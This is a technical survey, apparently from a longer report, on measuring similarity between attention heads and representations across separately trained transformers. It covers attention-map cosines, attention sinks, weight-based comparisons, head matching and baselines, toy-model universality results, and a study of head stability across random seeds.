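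Two heads with the same attention map may have unrelated outputs. For example, both may attend only to the previous token, but one passes on which word it was and the other passes on its position. Heads with different maps may also write nearly the same vector, as when a text repeats a name and one head attends to the first occurrence and the other to the second.

A head's attention map and output also depend on the earlier layers. If the map differs between two models, the cause may be the head's own weights or the residual stream it reads from.

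### The cosine between attention maps

The simplest comparison treats each map as one long vector. Bali and colleagues run both models on the same set of prompts $P$, take the cosine similarity of the two maps on each prompt, and average:

$$\bar s(h,h')=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\frac{\langle A_h(p),A_{h'}(p)\rangle_F}{\|A_h(p)\|_F\,\|A_{h'}(p)\|_F}.$$

$A_h(p)$ is head $h$'s map on prompt $p$, and $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle_F$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The residual streams don't need to be aligned.

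The formula gives the most influence to rows with sharply focused attention. A row with all its weight on one token has a squared length of 1, while a row that spreads its weight evenly over 50 tokens has a squared length of 0.02. Two heads can therefore score well if they agree on a few sharp rows, even if they disagree on many diffuse ones.

### How high unrelated maps score

Attention weights are never negative, so the cosine similarity between two heads' weights can't be negative either, and it is often far above zero for heads with nothing in common. The following calculation is original to this report.

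Take a text of $T$ tokens and a model that reads from left to right. One head attends evenly to all tokens so far, so row $i$ of its map contains $i$ weights of $1/i$. Another attends only to the previous token, so each row contains a single 1. (The first token has no predecessor and must attend to itself.) In row $i$ the maps overlap in one place and the product there is $1/i$. Adding up the rows gives $H_T=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1T$. The squared length of the first map is $\sum_i i\cdot\frac{1}{i^2}=H_T$, and that of the second is $T$. The cosine is therefore

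$$\frac{H_T}{\sqrt{H_T}\,\sqrt{T}}=\sqrt{\frac{H_T}{T}}.$$

The same approach works for other pairs of heads. If two heads each put all their weight on one random token in every row, they agree in row $i$ with probability $1/i$, and their expected cosine is $H_T/T$. A head that always attends to the first token agrees with the previous-token head only in the first two rows, so their cosine is $2/T$.

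| Tokens | Even v. previous-token | Two random pickers | First-token v. previous-token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Scores are high on short texts because there are few tokens to choose from. Bali and colleagues cut the same 20 prompts to between 5 and 50 words and found that similarity between runs fell as prompts grew longer. Over roughly that range, the score between the even head and the previous-token head also falls, from 0.68 to 0.30, although neither head's behaviour changes with length. Some of the fall that Bali and colleagues found may therefore come from the growing number of tokens.

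Longer prompts do not remove a second source of inflation. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token whatever it is, a pattern known as an attention sink. Suppose two heads each put a share $p$ of every row on the first token. Their cosine is lowest when each puts the rest on a single other token and the two never choose the same one. Even then it is at least

$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}.$$

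With $p=0.9$ this is $0.81/0.82$, or about 0.99. The two heads look almost identical whatever they do with the remaining tenth.

Heads that attend heavily to the first position are common. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured attention in GPT-2 Small on 300 texts of 40 tokens. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of the text gave the first position 56 per cent of their attention on average. They left out the first half because early tokens attend to the first position partly because few other positions are available. Two heads that each gave the first position 56 per cent of their attention would score at least 0.62.

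Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, counted the heads that gave the first token more than 30 per cent of their attention on average. On 64-token Wikipedia texts, these made up 73 per cent of the heads in Pythia-1B and 93 per cent in Llama-2-7B. In Mistral-7B the share was 98 per cent when the text began with the token that normally marks the start of a sequence, and 3 per cent without it. Adding or omitting that token could therefore change the similarities between attention maps throughout a model.

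### Weighting attention by what it carries

Attention to the first token usually moves little information. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that in a chat version of Llama-2-7B, sink tokens have much smaller value vectors than other tokens. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats the first token's value as zero, so attention to it only scales down the head's output. Under that assumption, a head that puts 90 per cent of its attention on the first token outputs the weighted average of the other tokens' values at a tenth of full strength.

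Two heads that both put most of their attention on the first token are alike in that both are nearly inactive, so it is better to report this weight separately than to ignore it. One can then delete the first column of each attention matrix, rescale each remaining row to sum to 1, and compare what is left. This does not remove every sink, because later tokens can also be sinks, as the eleventh token was for the Llama model in one text.

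A more general remedy is to multiply each attention weight by the size of the vector it carries. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) replaces the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ with $\|\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\|$, where $f(x_j)$ is the transformed value vector of token $j$. Leaving out biases, this is

$$\alpha_{ij}\,\|x_jW_VW_O\|.$$

In BERT, punctuation and the special markers that open a text and separate its sentences receive very large attention weights, but their contributions by this measure are generally small. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) describes the opposite case in GPT-2, where tokens with low attention can have much longer value vectors. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2, twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

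The rows and columns of the weighted table are still tokens, and rotating the residual stream doesn't change the length of a vector, so the tables of two models are directly comparable. The tables show how much each token contributes, but not in which direction.

To include direction, one must compare the outputs themselves. Different models use different coordinates for their outputs, so one must either align their residual streams or use a measure that ignores rotation, such as CKA. To plot all their heads, Bali and colleagues used a simpler description that rotation does not change, a table of the distances between a head's outputs on different prompts.

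### QK and OV products in shared coordinates

Maps and outputs describe a head only on the chosen texts. The QK and OV products avoid this restriction, but to compare them across models one must first rotate one residual stream onto the other. Li and Shen estimate the rotation from the weights:

$$G=\arg\min_{G^{\top}G=I}\|R^A-R^BG\|_F^2.$$

$R^A$ and $R^B$ contain weights that read from or write to the residual stream, such as the token embeddings. The embeddings are useful here because both models have one row per token in the same vocabulary, so the rows correspond. The same orthogonal Procrustes fit used for representations aligns the two matrices.

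Head $i$ of model A and head $j$ of model B then differ by

$$C_{ij}=\|W^A_{Q,i}W^{A\top}_{K,i}-G^{\top}W^B_{Q,j}W^{B\top}_{K,j}G\|_F^2+\|W^A_{V,i}W^A_{O,i}-G^{\top}W^B_{V,j}W^B_{O,j}G\|_F^2.$$

The first term compares where the heads attend, and the second compares what they write to the residual stream. If the two models' residual streams differ by more than a rotation, the remaining mismatch adds to the distance between every pair of heads.

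This kind of distance gives equal weight to every direction in the residual stream. For inputs that vary equally in all directions, the OV term is the average squared difference between the vectors the two heads write for the same token. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so two heads that behave alike on ordinary text may still be far apart by this measure because they differ in the other directions.

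The QK product also omits biases and rotary position encoding, both of which affect attention. GPT-2 adds a bias to its queries, and when Ran-Milo and colleagues set these biases to zero, average attention to the first position fell from 56 to 25 per cent. Two GPT-2 heads could therefore have the same QK product but very different attention maps. The product can include the biases if a constant 1 is appended to every residual stream vector and the bias is added to each weight matrix as an extra row. In models with rotary position encoding, $W_QW_K^{\top}$ gives the score only for a token attending to itself, so one has to compare $W_QR_{m-n}W_K^{\top}$ at several distances, where $R_{m-n}$ is the rotation for positions $m$ and $n$.

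### Two measures built for heads of one model

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compare the parts of the residual stream that heads use. The columns of a head's query matrix span a $d_h$-dimensional subspace, which contains the directions its queries respond to. The key, value and output matrices each define such a subspace too. With orthonormal bases $U$ and $U'$ for two subspaces, the Projection Kernel is

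$$\mathrm{PK}=\|U^{\top}U'\|_F^2=\sum_{i=1}^{d_h}\cos^2\theta_i.$$

The principal angles $\theta_i$ are the angles between pairs of directions, one from each subspace. The first pair is the closest, and each later pair is the closest at right angles to all earlier pairs. If the subspaces share $k$ mutually perpendicular directions and are otherwise at right angles, the score is $k$.

The matrices $M$ and $N$ can't change the score, because they leave each subspace unchanged. The score also doesn't depend on how strongly a head uses each direction or how it matches query directions to key directions. Two heads with the same query and key subspaces may therefore match these directions differently and attend to different tokens.

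Two random subspaces have an average Projection Kernel score of $d_h^2/d$, which serves as a chance level. For GPT-2 Small this is $64^2/768$, or 5.3 out of a possible 64, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Yamagiwa and colleagues warn against treating a comparison with this baseline as a strict significance test, because even the weight pairings closest to random had a noticeably different spread of scores from random subspaces.

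One test of the Projection Kernel used groups of heads in GPT-2 Small that earlier research had identified as doing the same job. Pairs of heads that came from the same group scored higher than pairs that did not about 81 per cent of the time with the Projection Kernel, 79 per cent with a Procrustes score and 72 per cent with linear CKA applied to the weights. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The Projection Kernel therefore detects shared function to some degree, but its lead over Procrustes is small.

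O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Key Value Attention*, wanted to know how varied the heads of one layer are. They represent each head by its QK product $A_h=W_{Q,h}W_{K,h}^{\top}$ and compute the similarity of every pair:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{\langle A_i,A_j\rangle_F}{\|A_i\|_F\,\|A_j\|_F}.$$

This gives a Gram matrix, a table of similarities with one row and one column per head. They centre it by subtracting the row and column means and adding back the overall mean:

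$$s'_{ij}=s_{ij}-\frac1H\sum_k s_{ik}-\frac1H\sum_k s_{kj}+\frac1{H^2}\sum_{k,l}s_{kl}.$$

Centring removes what all $H$ heads have in common. If $v_i$ is the $i$-th eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues, the effective rank $\exp(-\sum_i v_i\log v_i)$ estimates how many independent directions the heads vary along. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters and 18 heads per layer, the effective rank of standard attention was 94.0 per cent of the number of heads. Centring removes one dimension, so the maximum is $17/18$, or 94.4 per cent.

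The heads of a layer are thus almost as varied as this measure allows. But unrelated matrices of this size are nearly perpendicular, so randomly chosen heads would also score close to the maximum. The measure can reveal redundant heads, but it can't distinguish specialised heads from arbitrary ones. It also leaves out the OV product, so it covers only where heads attend.

Both measures assume a shared residual stream, so comparing heads across models requires first applying the rotation $G$ to the second model's weights. The Gram matrix could then include the heads of both models. For two layers of 12 heads, one from each model, its effective rank would be at most 11 if every head had an exact counterpart in the other model, and close to 23 if the heads were unrelated.

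### Finding each head a partner

Once every pair of heads has a score $S_{ij}$, a matching rule selects which pairs to use. For each head $i$, Bali and colleagues take the highest score with any head in the same layer of another model, $\max_j S_{ij}$, and average it over all the other training runs to obtain the head's stability. In a variant, the matching head may come from any layer, since two runs may learn the same function at different depths.

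The alternative is a one-to-one assignment, which uses each head once and picks the ordering $\pi$ that maximises $\sum_i S_{i\pi(i)}$. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best ordering without trying every ordering. Li and Shen use a one-to-one assignment that minimises the sum of the distances $C_{ij}$ between matched heads.

Matching each head to its most similar head in the other model solves the reordering problem, but it allows several heads to share one partner. Bali and colleagues argue that it makes Hungarian matching, which pairs heads one to one, unnecessary, but the two methods can give different scores. Suppose a layer in model A has two previous-token heads and one head that attends evenly, while the same layer in model B has a previous-token head, an even head and a first-token head. On texts of 10 tokens, each head in A has a perfect match in B, so the average similarity is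 1. Starting from B, the first-token head's best match is A's even head, at 0.54, and the average is 0.85. Hungarian matching pairs A's second previous-token head with B's first-token head, at 0.20, and the average falls to 0.73.

All three figures are correct. The first shows that every head in A has a counterpart in B, the second that B has a head with no counterpart in A, and the third that the layers divide their heads among functions differently. Reporting only the first would hide the head that A lacks.

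*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) describes this trade-off for individual units in image networks. The best-match total can never be lower than the one-to-one total, because best matching lets several units share a partner. In the networks studied, the two rules agreed for most well-matched units, but where they disagreed, the one-to-one match was often much worse. The paper suggests that one network might use six units for faces where another uses five, so one-to-one matching would leave the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. Attention heads have the same problem, since one head can split into two with the same map.

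Choosing the best match from many candidate heads also inflates the score, as it does for layers. Suppose unrelated heads have independent scores that follow a bell curve with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.10. The highest of 12 scores is about 0.46 on average, and the highest of 144 is about 0.56. Gröger and colleagues prove that for $M$ candidates the increase is at most proportional to $\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$, where $\sigma$ measures the spread of the chance scores. Averaging over more runs doesn't remove the inflation, because each run's score is already inflated. Averaging over more prompts reduces random variation, but a candidate with a diffuse, generic attention map will still match many heads fairly well.

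The matching rule also affects the choice of measure. The distance $C_{ij}$ depends on the size of the products, so a head with very small weights may be the nearest candidate for many unrelated heads. A one-to-one assignment removes this advantage, because it uses every head exactly once and the squared sizes add up to the same total in any ordering. However, pairs of heads with large weights still count for more in the sum. Cosine similarity avoids both problems.

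### Choosing a baseline

One can compare a head's attention map on one text with another head's map on a different text of the same length, and repeat the search for the best match on these mismatched texts. The resulting score reflects only patterns that don't depend on the words, such as attending to the first token. Shuffling the inputs, which works for CKA, can't be applied directly to attention maps, because the fifth token can attend to five positions and the fiftieth to fifty.

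Some heads attend by position alone, whatever the text. Two previous-token heads, for example, agree perfectly even on mismatched texts, so a baseline computed on such texts would cancel a genuine match. Other heads in the same model provide a second baseline. If a head's best match in another run scores 0.8, but another head in its own layer also scores 0.8, the match is not specific to that head. The best match in the other run must be compared with the best match within the layer. The head's average similarity to the rest of its layer, which Bali and colleagues use to measure how common its pattern is, would be too low a baseline.

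Chance levels also differ between pairs of heads, so a single threshold may not suit them all. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that when candidates have different chance levels, correcting the maximum can change or even reverse a trend, because the threshold tends to follow the candidate with the highest chance level. In a layer with one very diffuse head, such a threshold could hide a good match between two sharply focused heads. Correcting each pair before looking for the maximum avoids this, although the search still needs a correction.

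A map similarity of 0.7 therefore means little by itself. On 5-token prompts, a head that attends evenly and a previous-token head would score about that much. On 50-token prompts the same pair would score only 0.30, but two heads with strong sinks could still reach 0.7. Interpreting the score requires knowing the prompt length, whether the prompts began with a start marker, how many candidates the search covered, and what unrelated heads score under the same conditions.

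## Theory and toy models: when the same function allows different representations

Two networks that compute the same function can have a low similarity score, even a properly calibrated one, and two that compute different functions can have a high score. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) demonstrates both cases in a network simple enough to solve exactly.

### A network whose solutions are all known

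The network has one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. It turns an input $x$, written here as a column, into hidden activations $h=W_1x$, and these into an output $W_2h=W_2W_1x$. The output therefore depends only on the product of the two weight matrices. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$(W_2A^{-1})(AW_1)=W_2W_1,$$

so a second network can give the same outputs with hidden activations $Ah$ instead of $h$.

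Once its attention weights are fixed, an attention head is a network of this kind. Its value vectors are the hidden layer, and $A$ corresponds to the matrix $N$.

The hidden layer can also carry information that the task does not need, as long as $W_2$ keeps it from affecting the output. Braun and colleagues derive a formula for all pairs of matrices that reach the lowest possible training error, and show that these pairs allow almost any hidden representation. In one demonstration, they trained a network to place 16 items in a hierarchy (a pea is a plant and a vegetable, but not an animal) and found weights that solved the task while the hidden activations, plotted as an image, formed an elephant.

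### What removes the freedom

Random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the inputs raises the expected loss by $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\|W_2W_1\|_F^2$. This increase depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, so robustness to input noise cannot favour one hidden representation over another that gives the same product. Low error on new data cannot do so either, because it depends only on the network's outputs.

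Noise in the weights is different. An error in $W_2$ does more damage when the hidden activations are large, and $W_2$ amplifies any error in $W_1$. With $P$ training inputs as the columns of $X$, and the two noise levels suitably scaled, the expected loss is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\|W_1X\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2\right)+\text{constant}.$$

The solutions that minimise this sum have hidden-layer representations that differ only by a rotation or reflection on the training inputs. The similarities between those inputs are therefore the same in all these solutions, so the CKA between any two of them is 1.

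Minimising the sum of the squared weights, $\|W_1\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2$, also leaves solutions that differ only by rotations and reflections, but it generally gives a different table unless the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, pushes networks towards such solutions, which may help explain why it makes attention heads more stable across seeds.

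These results describe which solutions exist, but training may find only some of them. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, study a related class of linear networks with any number of layers. They prove that training two such networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small random batches of data, leads to representations that match up to a rotation. This holds for every pair of layers, even if the networks differ in width, depth and training data. Most of the lowest-loss solutions lack this property, so it must come from the training procedure.

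A companion paper, *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025), reports the same alignment in two linear networks trained on differently transformed images of handwritten digits. It leaves nonlinear networks to future work, and Ziyin and Chuang identify at least six ways the alignment can fail. The proof is good evidence that a large space of solutions need not produce diverse trained networks, but it does not guarantee the same for transformers.

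### Stretching one direction

A small example shows how far CKA can fall while the function stays the same. Suppose the hidden layer has $d$ uncorrelated directions, each with variance 1. Multiply the activations along one of them by $t$, and let the next layer divide by $t$. The outputs do not change. The variances in the altered network are $t^2,1,\dots,1$, so the CKA between the two hidden layers is

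$$\frac{t^2+d-1}{\sqrt d\,\sqrt{t^4+d-1}},$$

which approaches $1/\sqrt d$ as $t$ grows.

| Directions | $t=2$ | $t=5$ | $t=10$ | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

For the 64 value directions of a GPT-2 Small head, the limit would be 0.125. Procrustes distance behaves similarly, approaching 1.8 out of a possible 2 for 100 directions. Mean CCA stays at 1 throughout, and stitching with a linear map still works perfectly.

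Training probably avoids the most extreme cases. If both layers start with a weight of 1 along the stretched direction, stretching by a factor of $t$ raises the sum of their squared weights from 2 to $t^2+1/t^2$, about 100 when $t=10$. Weight decay would penalise that heavily. The penalty for a stretch by a factor of 2 is much smaller, yet with ten directions such a stretch already lowers CKA to 0.82.

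### The same representation with a different function

Conversely, if two networks share $W_1$ but differ in $W_2$, their hidden activations are identical and CKA is 1, but their outputs can be completely different. For example, flipping the sign of $W_2$ flips the sign of every output.

Braun and colleagues also tested whether a common comparison method, using linear regression to predict one network's hidden activations from another's, can detect a shared function. They moved networks at random among the solutions to a task and compared them. Predictions were slightly better on average when the two networks computed the same function, but the type of solution mattered more. Hidden activations that carried superfluous information predicted those of other networks well, while minimal representations predicted them poorly, even when the function was the same.

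### Elephants in a nonlinear network

Networks with a nonlinearity keep most of this freedom, although it takes other forms. Braun and colleagues trained a network on the MNIST handwritten digits, using 1,024 hidden units with the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. They adjusted the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together looked like a picture of two elephants, while keeping the predicted digit the same for every training image. This constraint is looser than keeping the outputs fixed, since the network's confidence could change.

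Other changes preserved the network's outputs exactly on the data. One can multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. One can also duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, or add units whose outgoing weights are zero. Another option is to alter the weights on input directions that never vary in the data, such as pixels that are always blank. Adding units with zero outgoing weights is enough to make the table of similarities between inputs look unrelated to the task.

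Braun and colleagues applied these four changes to eight trained networks and then added noise. Input noise harmed only the networks with altered weights on unused input directions. Weight noise harmed the networks with rescaled, extra or duplicated units more than it harmed the originals, although duplication did less damage because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. With almost no noise, none of the changes increased the test error. The pattern matches the linear theory, but the experiment altered networks after training, so it doesn't measure how much separately trained networks differ.

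### Similar in what they contain

Almudévar and Ortega prove that similar representations imply similar functions, but that the converse does not hold. This seems to contradict the sign-flip example, but the difference is in the definitions. They count two representations $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ of an input $X$ as similar if neither contains information about $X$ that the other lacks, meaning that each has zero mutual information with $X$ once the other is known. Functional similarity is the same condition with the correct answer $Y$ in place of $X$. If $X$ determines $Y$, two representations with the same information about the input must also have the same information about the answer. The converse fails because two networks can both keep what the task requires but discard different details of the rest.

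"Function" here means what an ideal readout could extract from the representation, whereas Braun and colleagues use the word for what the network's actual readout computes. When the sign of $W_2$ flips, the outputs change, but an ideal readout could still extract the same answers from the hidden layer. Both results are therefore correct. For two trained language models, though, we usually want to explain the actual outputs, which the guarantee does not cover.

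Under this definition, the original and stretched layers are perfectly similar because stretching loses no information. They become dissimilar only if the maps allowed between them are restricted to rotations and uniform scaling. Almudévar and Ortega prove that allowing a richer family of maps can never lower the similarity score. On simple feed-forward networks, CKA closely tracked the version of the score that allows only rotation and uniform scaling ($R^2=0.94$).

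They tested the theory on 58 image models, making 12,459 comparisons between layers. When each layer in a pair could be reconstructed almost perfectly from the other, stitching nearly always preserved more than 95 per cent of the accuracy. Stitching often worked just as well for layers with low representational similarity. None of the models were transformers.

### Nearly equal outputs are not enough

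*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) covers language models directly. Such a model gives each possible next token $y$ a score $f(x)^{\top}g(y)$, where $f(x)$ is the final representation of the text so far and $g(y)$ is a vector for the token. If two models assign exactly the same probabilities everywhere, a known theorem implies that their final representations differ only by an invertible linear map. The theorem requires the vectors to span the whole space, which GPT-2 easily meets with about 50,000 tokens. Two models with identical outputs can therefore still differ by the kind of stretch that lowers CKA.

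Nielsen and colleagues prove that the conclusion can fail completely when the probabilities are only nearly the same. They start with a model in which each text's representation points most closely towards the vector of its correct answer. For a second model, they shuffle the answer vectors and move the representations along with them. Each representation still points most closely towards its correct answer, but the vectors of different wrong answers are now nearby. As the answer vectors grow longer, both models become almost certain of the correct answer, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them shrinks towards zero. The representations don't change as this happens, and no linear map connects those of one model to those of the other.

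Similarly, some pairs of image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 performed about equally well despite having quite different representations. The construction describes language models less convincingly because it relies on near-certain predictions, while ordinary text usually has several plausible continuations. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations.

### Strong and weak universality

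It is easier to find out whether different random seeds lead to different solutions in practice when the task is simple enough for researchers to read the learned algorithm from the weights. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, use such tasks to distinguish between two hypotheses. Under strong universality, all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits (groups of connected units that each do a particular job). Under weak universality, models share only underlying principles, which each may implement in a somewhat arbitrary way.

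Their tasks come from group theory, the mathematics of operations that can be combined and undone. The main example is $S_5$, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects. Given two rearrangements $a$ and $b$, the network must output $ab$, the rearrangement that has the same effect as applying both.

Chughtai and colleagues propose that the networks use irreducible representations (irreps), which are sets of matrices rather than activations. An irrep assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each element $a$ so that $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$, and cannot be broken into smaller irreps. In their account, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate $c$ by the trace of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, which is always highest for the correct answer.

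The algorithm is easiest to picture for modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock with $n$ hours. An irrep with frequency $k$ turns the number $a$ into a rotation by $2\pi ka/n$. Multiplying two rotations adds their angles. The score for candidate $c$ is $2\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/n)$, which peaks when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo $n$.

Any irrep that gives each element its own matrix can solve the task, so different networks can learn different irreps. Across 50 seeds on $S_5$, networks most often learned the sign irrep, which records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the standard irrep, which uses 4×4 matrices. Three others appeared less often, and the largest irrep never appeared. Most networks learned two irreps, but some learned more. Chughtai and colleagues also trained feed-forward networks and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds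 each. They found the same algorithm in every network, but the irreps varied from seed to seed. They concluded that weak universality held but strong universality did not.

### Disagreement about the algorithm

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same feed-forward architecture but interpreted what it had learned differently. They trained 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on $S_6$, the rearrangements of six objects. Nearly all the hidden units responded to cosets, which are sets such as "all rearrangements that send object 1 to position 5". A unit's contributions from $a$ and $b$ cancelled when $ab$ belonged to its coset, so an active unit indicated that $ab$ was outside that coset. Apart from the one-dimensional sign irrep, they found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices.

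One experiment favours their account. ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs, so a unit can also output zero when $ab$ lies outside its coset. The absolute value is zero only when the contributions cancel. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value in the trained $S_5$ networks reduced the average loss from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$, an improvement the matrix account does not predict.

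The dispute affects how different the seeds appear. Stander and colleagues found that units for one type of coset could line up with either of two irreps, depending on the run. Under the irrep account, these are different circuits, even though they behave identically. Some of the variation that Chughtai and colleagues reported between seeds may therefore come from how they described the circuits.

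Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, combine the two accounts. In their description, the weights contain a small set of vectors that the matrices of an irrep rearrange among themselves. A complete circuit needs at least one hidden unit for every ordered pair of these vectors. The standard irrep of $S_5$ can use a set of five vectors, which requires 25 units. A related irrep with matrices of the same size needs at least ten vectors, and so at least 100 units. This explains why networks learn the standard irrep much more often, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The choice of irrep still varies with the seed, but networks more often learn circuits that need fewer units.

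To check their description, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights, without trying every input. The program guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on $S_5$. The coset description alone gave no useful guarantee for any of the networks. The new description also gave no useful guarantee for roughly half of them, and many of these visibly did not match the described structure. Some had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at a poorer solution. Even on this small task, networks trained from different seeds may differ in more than which irreps they use.

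### One algorithm, no linear similarity

Modular addition produced a similar dispute about attention. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues reported that transformers with ordinary attention learned a "clock" circuit, which adds angles, while those with fixed, uniform attention learned a "pizza" circuit, which adds the two points on the circle as vectors. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues re-examined one original model of each kind in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). In both, the inputs to a group of hidden units with the same frequency formed a flat disc, and two principal components explained over 99 per cent of the variance. The two designs were also almost indistinguishable across hundreds of newly trained networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock circuit, as originally described, does not arise naturally, and that the two designs are no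 longer evidence against universality.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes what such networks share at a higher level, even though their detailed circuits can differ. The Chinese Remainder Theorem makes it possible, for instance, to recover a number below 15 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. The networks use an approximate version of this, in which each frequency narrows down the possible answers and a few frequencies together leave only one.

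This is evidence for weak universality. Before comparing the discs, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues relabelled the inputs to put every group of units on a common frequency. Standard similarity measures don't include this step. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies in which networks trained on modular addition arranged the numbers in a circle. Suppose two networks do this for addition modulo 59, one with frequency 17 and the other with frequency 21. Sines and cosines of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the full set of numbers, so CKA and CCA between the two sets of embeddings are both exactly zero, and no linear map can turn one circle into the other. A nonlinear map can, because 59 is prime, so each circle gives every number its own point. If each network instead used five equally strong frequencies and they had two in common, CKA would be 0.4, even though both networks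 would run the same algorithm and give the same answers.

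## Attention maps compared across retrained language models

Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 language models to find out whether the heads of one run reappear in the others. Most are small models with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, and half of the 12 designs leave out the feed-forward layers. They trained each design with two optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into weight updates), 50 times per optimiser with different seeds. Ten runs of GPT-2 Small, five per optimiser, bring the total to 26 configurations.

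The small models were trained on two billion tokens from C4, a collection of web pages. GPT-2 Small was trained on nine billion tokens from OpenWebText, an open recreation of the data OpenAI used for the original GPT-2. The 8-layer design with 8 heads per layer and feed-forward layers has about 25 million parameters, not counting embeddings.

The team compared the heads on 100 prompts written by ChatGPT, each 15 to 80 tokens long. The prompts are unfinished openings of stories, emails, recipes, contracts and code snippets. For each configuration, one run serves as the anchor, and each of its heads gets the stability score defined earlier, with matches restricted to the same layer. The published curves therefore show how well the anchor's heads match heads in 49 other models, or in only four others for GPT-2 Small.

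### The dip in the middle layers

In the 8-layer, 8-head model with feed-forward layers, average stability falls from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rises again towards the end. Other configurations with 8 or 12 layers show a similar dip, with the least stable layer about 40 to 80 per cent of the way through the model. In some layers all the heads are about equally stable, while in others a few heads recur reliably and the rest do not, so the average alone does not show how stability varies among heads.

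Allowing a head to match any head in any layer of the other model raises the scores only slightly. Most heads' best matches are still at the same depth or close to it. This is some of the study's best evidence that the matches are not arbitrary, since random matching in an 8-layer model would put only an eighth of them in the same layer. Heads in the middle layers match heads in neighbouring layers more often than early and late heads do.

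An average like this may not describe every kind of head. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) finds that, across seeds of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, heads attending to the previous token appear at about the same point in training but in different places in the network.

Bali and colleagues also plotted heads from all the configurations, using the tables of output distances mentioned earlier. The heads grouped by relative depth, regardless of how many layers their model had. They conclude that a head's role depends more on its position in the stack than on the architecture. But the distances are Euclidean, so they grow with the size of the outputs. If output size changes steadily with depth, that could produce some of this grouping even without a shared role.

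Heads within a middle layer are less similar to one another than heads within an early or late layer. So the middle-layer heads, which are the hardest to match across training runs, are also the most distinctive within a single run.

### What unrelated heads would score

The study has no chance baseline, whether from mismatched texts, untrained models or the best match within a head's own layer, so a score of 0.70 is hard to interpret.

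The score of two unrelated heads depends heavily on how sharply they focus. Suppose the scores $s$ that go into the softmax follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, independently in each head. Attention weights are proportional to $e^s$, so over a long row the cosine similarity of the two heads approaches

$$\frac{(\mathbb{E}\,e^{s})^2}{\mathbb{E}\,e^{2s}}=e^{-\sigma^2}.$$

| Spread of scores, $\sigma$ | Cosine of two unrelated heads |
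|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 0.37 |
| 1.5 | 0.11 |
| 2.0 | 0.02 |

The same formula gives a rough baseline for untrained models. In the small models, the residual stream has width 512 and the initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.035. Each coordinate of a query or key then has a variance of about $512\times0.035^2=0.64$, and the score, after division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, has a variance of $0.64^2=0.41$. Two untrained heads would therefore have a cosine of about 0.66 on a long row. Over a whole prompt of 50 tokens, it would be close to 0.8, because the first few rows cover only a few tokens.

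So two untrained heads would look more alike than a typical trained layer-5 head and its best match. The dip still reflects real differences. Two heads with the same attention pattern score 1 however sharp the pattern is, so an average of 0.70 means that many heads in layer 5 have no exact counterpart. But the score falls whenever heads become more selective, and it recovers only if they become selective in the same way. High stability could therefore mean either that the runs have learned the same specialised pattern or that they have barely specialised.

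### Simple heads in the early layers

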